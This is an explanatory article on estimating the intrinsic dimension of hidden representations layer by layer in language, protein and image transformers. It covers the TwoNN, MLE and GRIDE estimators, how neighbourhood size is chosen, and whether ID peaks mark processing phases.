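# Intrinsic dimension across the layers of transformers as evidence for processing phases

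## What does it mean for a layer to have an intrinsic dimension?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the set locally. A transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models and many models of proteins and images, turns every input into long vectors of numbers and revises them layer by layer. At each layer, researchers can collect the vectors that many inputs produce and estimate the ID of that set. The curve of ID against depth is called the ID profile. In many trained networks it rises to a peak and then falls, and several groups have taken that shape as evidence that the network works in phases. The widely cited *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) connects a peak in language models with the first abstract representation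 of a text's grammar and meaning.

### From texts to point clouds

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or amino acids, in a protein model). An embedding table assigns each token a vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, called layers here. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

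Each block adds its output to what is already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden vector at one position after layer $\ell$. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. This matters for ID profiles in two ways. The vector keeps the same length throughout, 4,096 numbers in all five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, so a rise in ID cannot come from the vector getting longer. And each layer's vector contains every term of the vector before it, so the 32 values on the profile of a 32-layer model are not 32 independent observations.

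A 20-token text has 20 hidden vectors at every layer, but most studies use one point per text. Cheng and colleagues use the last token's vector because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last receives information from the whole text. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) uses the mean-pooled vector, the average over all positions, which allows proteins of different lengths to be compared.

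Running 10,000 texts through a model then yields a point cloud of 10,000 points at each layer, with the same texts used at every layer. A single hidden vector has no ID, so "the dimension of layer 12" is shorthand for the dimension of a particular set of inputs, represented in a particular way, at layer 12. What the ID describes can therefore depend on how the cloud is built. For example, *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) builds each cloud from the words of one document, about 1,200 vectors on average. Its estimates describe how words vary within a document, whereas Cheng and colleagues measure how whole texts vary.

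### A rolled sheet in a room

Locating a point on a rolled sheet of paper in a room takes three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is three. Locating the same point on the sheet itself takes only two, the distance along the sheet and the distance across it. The intrinsic dimension (ID) is therefore two, however tightly the paper is rolled. For a transformer, the ambient space is the 4,096-dimensional space of hidden vectors, and the working assumption is that the cloud of these vectors lies on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface of much lower dimension.

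One way to make this exact is to count neighbours. Draw a small ball around a point on the sheet. Doubling its radius quadruples the amount of paper inside, whereas in a solid block doubling the radius would multiply the contents by eight. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^d$. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, work with the formal version, the pointwise dimension:

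$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Here $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a randomly drawn data point lands within distance $r$ of $x$. Mathematicians define dimension in several other ways, and the main definitions agree on smooth manifolds (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*).

Real data never reach the limit. Paper has thickness, and at distances shorter than that thickness the sheet is three-dimensional. At distances longer than the gap between turns, a ball includes several turns of the roll, which starts to look like a three-dimensional solid. The estimate is two only at distances in between. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about neural representations, where noise hides the manifold's dimension at small distances and curvature can distort the estimate at large ones. An ID estimate therefore always applies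 to a particular neighbourhood size.

A single curve with enough bends can pass through every point of any finite dataset, which would give every dataset a dimension of one. Binnie and colleagues conclude that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. The dimension belongs to the region where points from the underlying distribution can fall, and estimating it requires assuming that this region does not bend too sharply. The number of points needed to fill a region evenly also grows exponentially with its dimension. With 10,000 texts, a grid with two points along each axis can have at most 13 dimensions. Estimators can use fewer points because they assume a lot about how points are spread around each other.

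Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most. Counting how many of them account for, say, 90% of the variance gives the dimension of a flat space that nearly contains the cloud, which can be larger than the cloud's ID. For the rolled sheet the count would typically be three, because no flat plane comes close to containing the roll. In real networks the gap can be much wider. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, needed about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, but estimated the ID at about 18 from distances between neighbouring points. They then generated an artificial Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations. PCA gives the same result for both clouds by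 construction, yet the estimated ID of the artificial cloud was about a hundred times larger and kept growing as they added points. They concluded that the real cloud is low-dimensional and strongly curved.

Language models also have small IDs. Cheng and colleagues report values on the order of ten in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22 for six models whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 entries, or 1 to 3% of the ambient dimension. A low-dimensional cloud can still vary in all 2,048 entries, just as the rolled sheet extends in all three directions of the room.

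### Where ID profiles came from

Earlier studies had followed dimension through small networks or a few layers of large ones. Ansuini and colleagues were the first to track it systematically, in 14 convolutional networks, the design that dominated image recognition before transformers. Each network had already been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The team took 500 images from each of the seven biggest categories, estimated the ID of each category's cloud at selected layers, and averaged the results.

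Nearly all the curves had what the paper calls a "hunchback" shape. In the two larger families of networks, ID rose to between 100 and 120 at roughly 20 to 40% of the depth, then fell towards the output. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound, so the hump's height is much less certain than its presence. Layers in these networks also differ in width. In VGG-16, the vector grows from 150,528 numbers at the input to 802,816 at the first layer they measured, and later shrinks to 4,096. But the ID kept rising after the width began to fall, so width alone can't explain the shape.

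In the last hidden layer, the ID, measured on about 2,000 training images from all categories, ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with a lower ID tended to make fewer errors on new images, where an error means that the right label was not among the network's top five guesses. The correlation between ID and error was 0.94. This is a strong correlation, but the sample was small, the networks had closely related designs, and the experiment did not change a network's ID to see whether its accuracy also changed.

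Training affected the shape of the profile. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the profile was almost flat. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, ID grew in the second half of the network instead of falling.

Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment is less well known but more important for interpreting a peak in ID. Their small digit network had no early rise in ID when trained on ordinary images. They then added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the input cloud so far along one direction that it resembled a line, and the ID of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of digits correctly, but its ID profile now had a hump. On this account, the early rise can come from the network discarding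 a feature that dominates the input but is irrelevant to the task. A peak may therefore reflect the presence of such a feature as much as the representation the network builds.

Valeriani and colleagues extended the method from classifiers to transformers trained on proteins and images, and interpreted the curves as three phases of computation: expansion, compression and decoding. These transformers learn to reconstruct or continue their own input, so their last layers have to recover detail, whereas a classifier's last layers only have to separate categories. The most abstract representation in these transformers, if there is one, therefore probably lies somewhere in the middle layers.

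### What would count as a processing phase

A processing phase is a run of neighbouring layers that do one kind of work, with a change of work at its edges. Calling a stretch of the curve a phase should therefore be a claim about the function of its layers.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, make such a claim without using ID. They deleted single layers from language models, or swapped adjacent ones, and recorded how the predictions changed. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy when the altered layers were away from the ends of the network, but removing the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, they propose four stages, in which a model assembles tokens into words and names, builds features from the context, converts those features into candidate predictions, and finally removes features that blur the choice.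 Each stage has signatures that others can check. In the feature-building stage, for instance, small classifiers trained on the hidden vectors improve quickly while the model makes little progress towards its next-token prediction.

Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They warn that the boundaries between stages are "fuzzy" and that more than one stage can be under way at once, which does not fit the definition well. If two kinds of work overlap over ten layers, we can still draw a line somewhere in the middle, but only as a convenience for describing the network.

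### From a curve to a phase boundary

The argument from ID profiles to phases involves three inferences: from a change in estimated ID with depth to a change in the geometry of the representations, from that to a change in the function of the layers, and from that to a boundary between phases. Each inference needs further support.

The easiest claim to establish is that the estimate changes across layers. This requires using the same inputs and the same kind of vector at every layer, keeping the neighbourhood size fixed or stating a reason for varying it, and finding a difference between layers that exceeds the scatter between samples. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, repeat their estimates on five separate batches of 10,000 texts from each of three collections.

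Estimates can show how the true dimension changes across layers only if the estimator tracks that dimension or is wrong by a consistent amount at every layer. Consistent underestimation would preserve the shape of the curve, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that the error is not consistent and that rising profiles cannot reflect a rise in true dimension. The choice of inputs can also change the estimate for the same model. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) produce large shifts just by changing how many different nouns their texts end on.

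Inferring a layer's function from its geometry is harder, because either can change without the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) therefore requires that a number describing what a model does stay the same under any change of coordinates that preserves the model's behaviour. One method for choosing how many principal components to keep failed this requirement in one of Karasan's tests, where 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed although the variances along the principal components had not. Karasan did not test ID estimates based on distances between neighbours, but rotations should not affect them, because a rotation preserves all distances. Stretching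 can change these estimates even when function is preserved. In the brightness experiment, the ID of the images fell by three quarters while the digits stayed perfectly legible to a trained network.

Layers can also do different work even when their ID is the same. Vallisa and colleagues note that the same ID "can correspond to very different geometries", because it doesn't show which points are neighbours. Two layers could both have an ID of 15 while one groups texts by topic and the other by their final word. A claim about function therefore needs evidence from outside the ID profile, such as classifiers trained on the hidden vectors or the effects of deleting layers. That evidence is more useful if it tracks the rises and falls in ID more closely than it tracks depth alone, since many things in a network change with depth.

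Even if all of that holds, the function could still change gradually, with no boundary anywhere. Lombardo and colleagues offer a recent example using a different geometric measure. For each layer of eight language models, they trained a map that predicts the next token from the hidden vector, then measured how much the directions that matter most to this map shift from one layer to the next. The resulting similarity curve rises, levels off and falls. Their procedure places one breakpoint in each half of the curve, which gives three phases covering on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. But the share of cases in which the map's top prediction matches the model's final choice changes continuously across both breakpoints.

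ID profiles raise the same problem. Cheng and colleagues place the end of a peak, by convention, at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, but any smooth hump has such a point whether or not what the layers do changes there. A functional measurement, such as the damage from deleting a layer, would be better evidence for a boundary if it stayed roughly steady inside the proposed phase and shifted within a few layers of its edge.

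## How is the dimension calculated from distances between points?

Researchers estimate a layer's ID by measuring the distance from each point in the layer's cloud to its nearest neighbours, then inferring the dimension from ratios of those distances. According to Schulte and Rügamer, the two most common estimators in work on neural networks are TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE). A third, GRIDE, is popular for language models. All three rely on the same fact about volume and differ mainly in which neighbours they compare.

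### From volumes to ratios

The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$. Suppose the points around a point $x$ are scattered at random with constant density, at least out to its second-nearest neighbour. Call the distances from $x$ to its first and second nearest neighbours $r_1$ and $r_2$. For a given $r_2$, the first neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$ around $x$. The probability that it lies within a smaller radius $r$ is therefore the ratio of the two balls' volumes, $(r/r_2)^d$.

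Now take the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, which is never below 1. It exceeds a value $m$ exactly when the first neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ of $x$, and the probability of that is $m^{-d}$. So

$$P(\mu \le m) = 1 - m^{-d}$$

This is a Pareto distribution whose only unknown is the dimension. The density of the points cancels out, so it can vary across the cloud as long as it is nearly constant within each small ball. The unit of distance also cancels out, so doubling the length of every vector in a layer would not change the layer's estimated ID.

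Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derived this law from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours and built TwoNN on it. The simplest version of the estimate comes from taking logarithms. The Pareto law implies that $\log \mu$ exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-dt}$, which is an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The average log ratio over all $N$ points is then an estimate of $1/d$, and turning it upside down gives

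$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

For example, if the mean log ratio is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. The same formula follows from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the dimension that makes the observed ratios most probable. The log-likelihood is $N \log d - (d+1)\sum \log \mu_i$, which is largest at $d = N / \sum \log \mu_i$. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) uses $N-1$ in the numerator to remove a slight upward bias, which makes no practical difference with thousands of points.

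Facco and colleagues themselves fitted a line. They sorted the ratios, used each one's rank to estimate $F$, the share of ratios at or below it, and plotted $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$. Under the Pareto law, the points fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. An advantage of fitting a line is that the largest ratios can be left out, since they often come from isolated points where the assumption of constant density fails. In a test on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme outliers, the slope was 6.05 with every point included and 22.16 without the top 10% of ratios. For a uniformly filled 14-dimensional cube, the two slopes were similar, at 14.09 and 13.91. Two papers that report TwoNN estimates may therefore have done slightly different calculations.

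The derivation also assumes continuous data. If two points coincide, $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. This happens at a language model's embedding layer, before any attention step, where all texts of the same length that end on the same token have the same last-token vector.

### Large dimensions from small differences

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.149 in 5 dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.017 in 40. The second neighbour is therefore typically only 3.5% farther away than the first in a 20-dimensional cloud, and 1.7% farther in a 40-dimensional one. An ID profile that climbed from 20 to 40 would show a large peak, but the typical ratio would fall by less than 0.02.

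Such small differences are still easy to detect with enough points. The standard error of the TwoNN estimate is roughly $d/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.2 for a dimension of 20 and 10,000 points. It would be about 0.6 for the clouds of about 1,200 vectors that Vallisa and colleagues obtained from single documents. Both errors are small compared with the rises and falls that researchers interpret as phases.

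Bias is a bigger concern because more data does not average it away. If something in the data shifted the mean log ratio from 0.05 to 0.04, the estimate would rise from 20 to 25, and a shift to 0.06 would lower it to 16.7. In one example of bias, Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three-dimensional space and added random noise to each coordinate. The curve has an ID of 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.91 to 3.08. The points were so dense that a point and its two nearest neighbours differed mostly by noise, which extends in all three directions. The interval is narrow because it covers only the expected variation between samples.

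The standard error also assumes that the ratios at different points are independent, but neighbouring points share some of their neighbours. Denti and colleagues looked for an effect of this in artificial two-dimensional data with constant density. They found a small but consistent bias when they compared the first neighbour with the second, or the second with the fourth, and the bias shrank at higher ranks. They think the most likely explanation is correlation between nearby ratios.

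### Using more neighbours

TwoNN discards everything beyond the second neighbour. The MLE, which is older, uses every distance up to the $k$-th neighbour. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), derived it from the same picture of points scattered at constant density. For a given distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour, the $k-1$ nearer ones lie evenly spread through the ball. Each of the log ratios $\log(r_k/r_j)$ then has an average of $1/d$ when the neighbours are taken in random order, so the natural estimate at a point $x$ is one over their mean:

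$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \log\big(r_k/r_j\big)}$$

This estimate is local and noisy. Levina and Bickel give its variance as about $d^2/(k-3)$, so with 20 neighbours in a 20-dimensional cloud, the estimates at individual points would have a standard deviation of nearly 5. A single estimate for the whole cloud requires averaging over points.

Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the local estimates, then averaged again over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. The ordinary mean is too high because a log ratio that is too small raises the estimate more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it. If the true mean log ratio is 0.05 and two points have values of 0.03 and 0.07, their errors cancel, but the local estimates are 33 and 14, which average to 24 instead of 20. On average, the estimate is inflated by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, or about 6% at $k = 20$ and 100% at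 $k = 3$. Levina and Bickel noted that replacing $k-1$ with $k-2$ in the formula would correct this. Binnie and colleagues recount that MacKay and Ghahramani, in a comment on the method, proposed averaging the inverses of the local estimates and then inverting the result. This is the harmonic mean, and with $k = 2$ it gives the TwoNN formula above.

GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced, returns to a single ratio per point but lets the two neighbours be farther away. It compares the distances to the neighbours of rank $n_1$ and $n_2$, so that $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$. The argument about volume carries over. The inner ball's share of the outer ball's volume is $\mu^{-d}$, and it behaves like the $n_1$-th smallest of $n_2-1$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Statisticians know the distribution of that quantity, and rewriting it in terms of $\mu$ gives the density

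$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, here a constant that does not involve $d$. For ranks 1 and 2 the density reduces to the Pareto law. Adding up the logarithm of $f$ over all points gives the log-likelihood:

$$\log L(d) = N\log d + (n_2-n_1-1)\sum_i \log(\mu_i^d-1) - \big((n_2-1)d+1\big)\sum_i \log\mu_i + \text{constant}$$

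No simple formula gives the value of $d$ that maximizes the likelihood, but the likelihood has only one peak, so a computer can find it easily. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains that the shape of the peak also gives error bars for $d$, which are narrower when the likelihood falls more steeply on either side.

The average log ratio shows what GRIDE measures. Moving out from neighbour $n_1$ to neighbour $n_2$ takes a series of steps, each from some neighbour $j$ to the next. For the ratio $r_{j+1}/r_j$ to exceed $m$, all $j$ nearer neighbours must lie within $r_{j+1}/m$, which has probability $m^{-jd}$. The logarithm of that step therefore averages $1/(jd)$, and adding up the steps gives

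$$E[\log \mu] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=n_1}^{n_2-1}\frac{1}{j}$$

For ranks 1 and 2 the sum is 1, so the expected log ratio is $1/d$. For ranks 32 and 64 the sum is about 0.70, so the expected log ratio is $0.70/d$. At higher ranks the sum approaches $\log 2$, or 0.693, as long as $n_2$ is twice $n_1$, because a ball with twice as many neighbours has about twice the volume, and so $2^{1/d}$ times the radius.

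At a dimension of 20, the 64th neighbour is typically about 3.6% farther away than the 32nd, which is hardly more than the gap between the first two. But each ratio is more reliable, because the standard deviation of the log ratio is about 18% of its mean for ranks 32 and 64, whereas in TwoNN it is as large as the mean.

Using neighbours as far out as the 64th requires a stronger assumption, that the density is roughly constant and the surface nearly flat over that distance. The MLE needs the same out to its $k$-th neighbour. Denti and colleagues prefer GRIDE to an MLE with the same reach because the MLE uses every neighbour up to the $k$-th, so the neighbourhoods of nearby points overlap heavily, which violates the assumption of independence. GRIDE uses only two neighbours per point, so two points are less likely to have one in common. The usual choice of $n_2 = 2n_1$ is based on simulations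 in which it worked well across dimensions with a reasonable amount of computation.

None of these estimators takes the ambient dimension into account, and Binnie and colleagues point out that an estimate can exceed it. When Denti and colleagues kept only 1% of the noisy spiral's points, TwoNN gave an estimate of 3.5 dimensions, although the points lay in three-dimensional space.

### Choosing a neighbourhood size

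On the same full spiral data, GRIDE estimated a dimension of 3.01 at ranks 2 and 4, 2.70 at ranks 100 and 200, 1.56 at ranks 250 and 500, and 0.997 at ranks 750 and 1,500. In larger neighbourhoods, the distances along the curve outweighed the noise, so the estimate came close to the true value of 1.

Large neighbourhoods can also distort the estimate, because they include more of the cloud's curvature, as in the rolled sheet, as well as changes in density and the cloud's edges. Levina and Bickel showed the effect on a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud, where the MLE was far too high at the smallest values of $k$, close to 5 by $k = 10$, and then drifted downwards as $k$ increased. The drift was larger in higher dimensions and smaller with more points.

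The usual remedy is to look for a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate barely changes. Facco and colleagues did this by thinning out the data, which makes each point's second neighbour farther away. In one test, they used 50,000 points on a flat plane, with slight noise in 20 other directions. With the full set, the noise raised the TwoNN estimate. With about 1,000 points the estimate levelled off at 2, the dimension of the plane, and with very few points it fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate was stable at about 13.4 in samples of 300 to 500 images, and the full set gave a higher value. TwoNN estimates from 1,000 texts and from 10,000 texts therefore refer to different neighbourhood sizes, even though both use the first two neighbours.

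Thinning discards data and can make the estimate imprecise. When Denti and colleagues kept only 5 of the 5,000 spiral points, TwoNN gave a dimension of 1.7 with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4. The main reason for using GRIDE is that it keeps every point and increases the neighbor ranks instead.

Apart from rounding, a trained transformer produces the same hidden vector every time it processes the same text, so the vectors contain no measurement error. Facco and colleagues use a broader definition of noise that does apply here. They distinguish "soft" directions, along which the data vary substantially, from directions in which the data vary so little that the variation may be irrelevant to the analysis. Their example is a large molecule, whose atoms could in principle move in many ways but are mostly held in place by their neighbours. In a language model, however, nobody knows in advance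 that a small variation is irrelevant, because a slight difference between two vectors could still affect the next token. The choice of neighbourhood size therefore partly determines which differences between texts count towards the dimension.

There may also be more than one stable range. Glielmo and colleagues note in *DADApy* (2022), which describes the software that several of these studies use, that a spiral can be one-dimensional at short distances and two-dimensional at longer ones, much like the rolled sheet. Both answers are correct. Statistical theory doesn't determine the neighbourhood size either. According to Binnie and colleagues, proofs that an estimator converges to the true dimension sometimes require the number of neighbours to grow with the sample while becoming an ever smaller share of it. Using 64 neighbours out of 10,000 points, or 0.64%, seems broadly consistent with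 that condition, but so would using 20 or 200.

Cheng and colleagues ran GRIDE at ranks that increased in powers of two, plotted the estimates for a few representative layers, and picked a flat stretch by eye. They then used a single pair of ranks for all layers of a given model on a given text collection. Usually $n_1$ was around 32, though it was 16 for the model OPT on a collection of novels and 128 for Mistral on the Pile, a large mixed collection. For Llama on the novels, it was 32 with ordinary text but 128 with the words in shuffled order, so those two curves differ in neighbourhood size as well as text.

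Using one pair of ranks for every layer prevents anyone from tuning the shape of the profile layer by layer. But the flat stretch may fall at different ranks in different layers, and a fixed rank does not correspond to a fixed distance. Schulte and Rügamer instead averaged GRIDE over six pairs of ranks, from 1 and 2 up to 32 and 64, which avoids choosing a single pair but mixes small neighbourhoods with larger ones. Osman and colleagues reported results for each of their six neighbourhood sizes separately, so readers can see how the estimate depends on the size. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) lets the neighbourhood size vary from point to point.

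Comparing these choices is harder than it should be, because papers use the letter $k$ for different things:

| Work | What $k$ names | Distances compared when $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | the nearer neighbour | 64th and 128th |
| Osman and colleagues | the farther neighbour | 32nd and 64th |
| Levina and Bickel | the farthest neighbour | 64th and each of the first 63 |

Other papers define the rank less precisely. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) ran GRIDE at 12 sizes, doubling the rank each time, and described $k$ as "the number of NNs [nearest neighbours] considered". Stating both ranks, $n_1$ and $n_2$, removes the ambiguity.

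### Linear measures of spread

Some studies of layers report a participation ratio or a matrix entropy, either of which can look like an ID on a plot. Both come from PCA and involve no neighbours. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ be the variances of the cloud along its principal components, and let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be each component's share of the total. The participation ratio is

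$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

and the matrix entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If the variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions, the participation ratio is $m$ and the entropy $H$ is $\log m$, so $e^H$ is also $m$. When the variance is uneven, the participation ratio and $e^H$ differ because the participation ratio squares the shares of variance, which gives more weight to the largest ones. For example, if a cloud has half its variance in one direction and the other half spread evenly over 50 more, the participation ratio is about 4, $e^H$ is about 14, and it takes 41 components to reach 90% of the variance. All three figures are correct, but they depend on whether one subtracts the average vector first. Without that step, an offset shared by every point counts as one dominant direction.

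These measures are stable and easy to compute, and they don't require choosing a neighbourhood size. But like the PCA counts described earlier, they can exceed the ID of a curved cloud. For points on a circle, the participation ratio and $e^H$ are both 2, although the ID is 1.

When a cloud is stretched, the participation ratio instead falls below the distance-based estimate. Levina and Bickel stretched a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud into a cigar shape by gradually increasing the correlation between its coordinates. Their estimate stayed close to 5 until the correlation was very near 1, whereas the participation ratio of the same cloud is already 2.5 at a correlation of 0.5.

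PCA can also approximate the ID of a curved surface when applied inside small neighbourhoods, by counting the directions with large variance. However, Binnie and colleagues found that the result can depend heavily on the threshold for "large". Over the whole cloud, the linear measures can move in the opposite direction to the ID from one layer to the next. For example, a layer that flattened a sheet's finer variation while bending the sheet through more directions would lower the ID and raise the matrix entropy.

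## What do the curves look like in protein and image transformers?

Valeriani and colleagues estimated ID profiles for two families of transformers that learn without labels. ESM-2 is a family of protein models. Its training hides some of the amino acids in each protein, and the model predicts them from the rest. Image GPT (iGPT) treats a small picture as a sequence of pixels and predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The protein clouds came from ProteinNet, a collection of 25,299 sequences, and the image clouds from 90,000 ImageNet photographs in 300 classes. Each protein or image contributed one mean-pooled vector per layer. (In a side test on a convolutional network, pooling lowered the ID but kept the shape of the curve.)

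They ran TwoNN on a random quarter of each cloud, because the estimates changed little between half and an eighth of the data. A quarter of ProteinNet is about 6,300 proteins, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 for an ID of 25. They also checked TwoNN's assumption of constant density, which held on average out to the sixth neighbour. A point's second neighbour in a quarter of the data is typically around its eighth in the full set, so the check fully supports the estimates only if they ran it on the reduced data.

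### An early peak, then a plateau or a dip

| Model | Layers | Vector length | ID at the early peak | ID after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 35M | 12 | 480 | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 650M | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 3B | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 | 5 to 7 |
| iGPT-S | 24 | 512 | about 25 | about 22 |
| iGPT-M | 36 | 1,024 | about 28 | about 22 |
| iGPT-L | 48 | 1,536 | about 32 | about 22 |

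In ESM-2, the ID peak takes up roughly the first third of the layers. The ID then stays on a low plateau for more than half of the network and rises again in the last layers, to about its value at the input. Larger models have higher peaks but not higher plateaus, even though the 3B model's vectors have five times as many components as the 35M model's. Valeriani and colleagues found the same peak, plateau and final rise in four other protein models (ESM-1b, ESM-1v, ProtBert and ProtT5).

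The plateau also roughly agrees with earlier estimates of 6 to 12 dimensions, which were calculated from distances between aligned amino acid sequences, without a neural network. Valeriani and colleagues infer that the plateau layers capture how much proteins have varied through evolution. This makes sense because, if a protein's nearest neighbours on the plateau are mostly its evolutionary relatives, the TwoNN estimate describes variation among those relatives rather than among proteins in general.

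The ID in iGPT never falls that far, dropping only to about 22 at around 40% of the depth. In the medium and large models, it then climbs to a second, shallower peak near the end before returning to about its input value. The smallest model has no second peak. An ID of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found in the last hidden layers of image classifiers, which, unlike iGPT, learned from labels. Valeriani and colleagues took this as a hint that iGPT's middle layers represent content similar to that in the classifiers' last hidden layers.

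### Which neighbours change

Valeriani and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap to measure how much each layer rearranges the points. For each input $i$, they listed its $k$ nearest neighbours at layer $\ell$ and again at the next layer, then counted the share that appeared on both lists. With $\mathcal{N}_k^{\ell}(i)$ for the list at layer $\ell$, the average over $N$ inputs is

$$\chi_k^{\ell,\ell+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\left|\mathcal{N}_k^{\ell}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\ell+1}(i)\right|}{k}$$

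An overlap of 1 means that every input keeps all its neighbours, and 0 means that every input loses all of them.

In ESM-2, the overlap is about 0.5 through the first 40% of the layers, so each layer replaces about half of a protein's neighbours. The overlap is above 0.9 on the plateau of the larger models, then drops in the final layers. In iGPT, it rises more gradually, from about 0.7 during the early peak to about 0.9 afterwards, and also drops at the end. The curves look similar for any $k$ from 1 to 50.

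Valeriani and colleagues treat the simultaneous changes in ID and overlap as evidence of distinct phases, but the two measures are not fully independent. In a cloud with an ID of 32, the twentieth neighbour is typically only about 2% farther away than the tenth, compared with about 12% when the ID is 6. The same small change to every vector would therefore swap many more neighbours at the peak than on the plateau. ID alone can't explain the changes in overlap, though, because iGPT's later layers keep about 90% of their neighbours at IDs above 20, where ESM-2 keeps only about half.

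### What the low-dimensional layers contain

Valeriani and colleagues tested the content of ESM-2's layers using remote homology, the relationship between proteins that share an ancestor and a similar structure but differ greatly in sequence. The SCOPe database sorts proteins into families and groups related families into superfamilies. For 10,256 SCOPe proteins from 288 superfamilies, the team looked at each protein's ten nearest neighbours, left out members of its own family, and counted how many belonged to its superfamily.

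The embedding layer contained no homology information. The overlap with superfamilies grew smoothly through the ID peak, levelled off at about 0.8 on the plateau, and fell abruptly to about 0.4 at the last layer. This pattern is better evidence for processing phases than a simple rise with depth would be, because the homology curve is flat where the ID is flat and falls at the last layer, where the ID rises. The match is looser at the early peak, because the homology curve has no distinct feature at the layer where the ID is highest.

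For iGPT, label overlap is the fraction of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that share its ImageNet label. It was highest at around 40% of the depth in all three models, reaching 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 from smallest to largest, compared with about 0.003 by chance. The ID also dips there in the medium and large models. The smallest model's ID has no second peak and so no clear dip, which shows that the labels can be best represented at that depth without a clear minimum in the ID.

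A fall in overlap doesn't mean that the information has gone, only that it has less influence on distances. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, tested every layer of 13 protein models with two simple predictors. One looks at a protein's ten nearest neighbours, and the other is a linear classifier, which can pick out useful directions and ignore the rest. The table gives their scores for predicting a protein's superfamily, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

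| Model | Neighbours, best layer | Neighbours, last layer | Linear, best layer | Linear, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 650M | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ESM-2 3B | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ProtT5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| ProGen2 Medium | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| ESMC 600M | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

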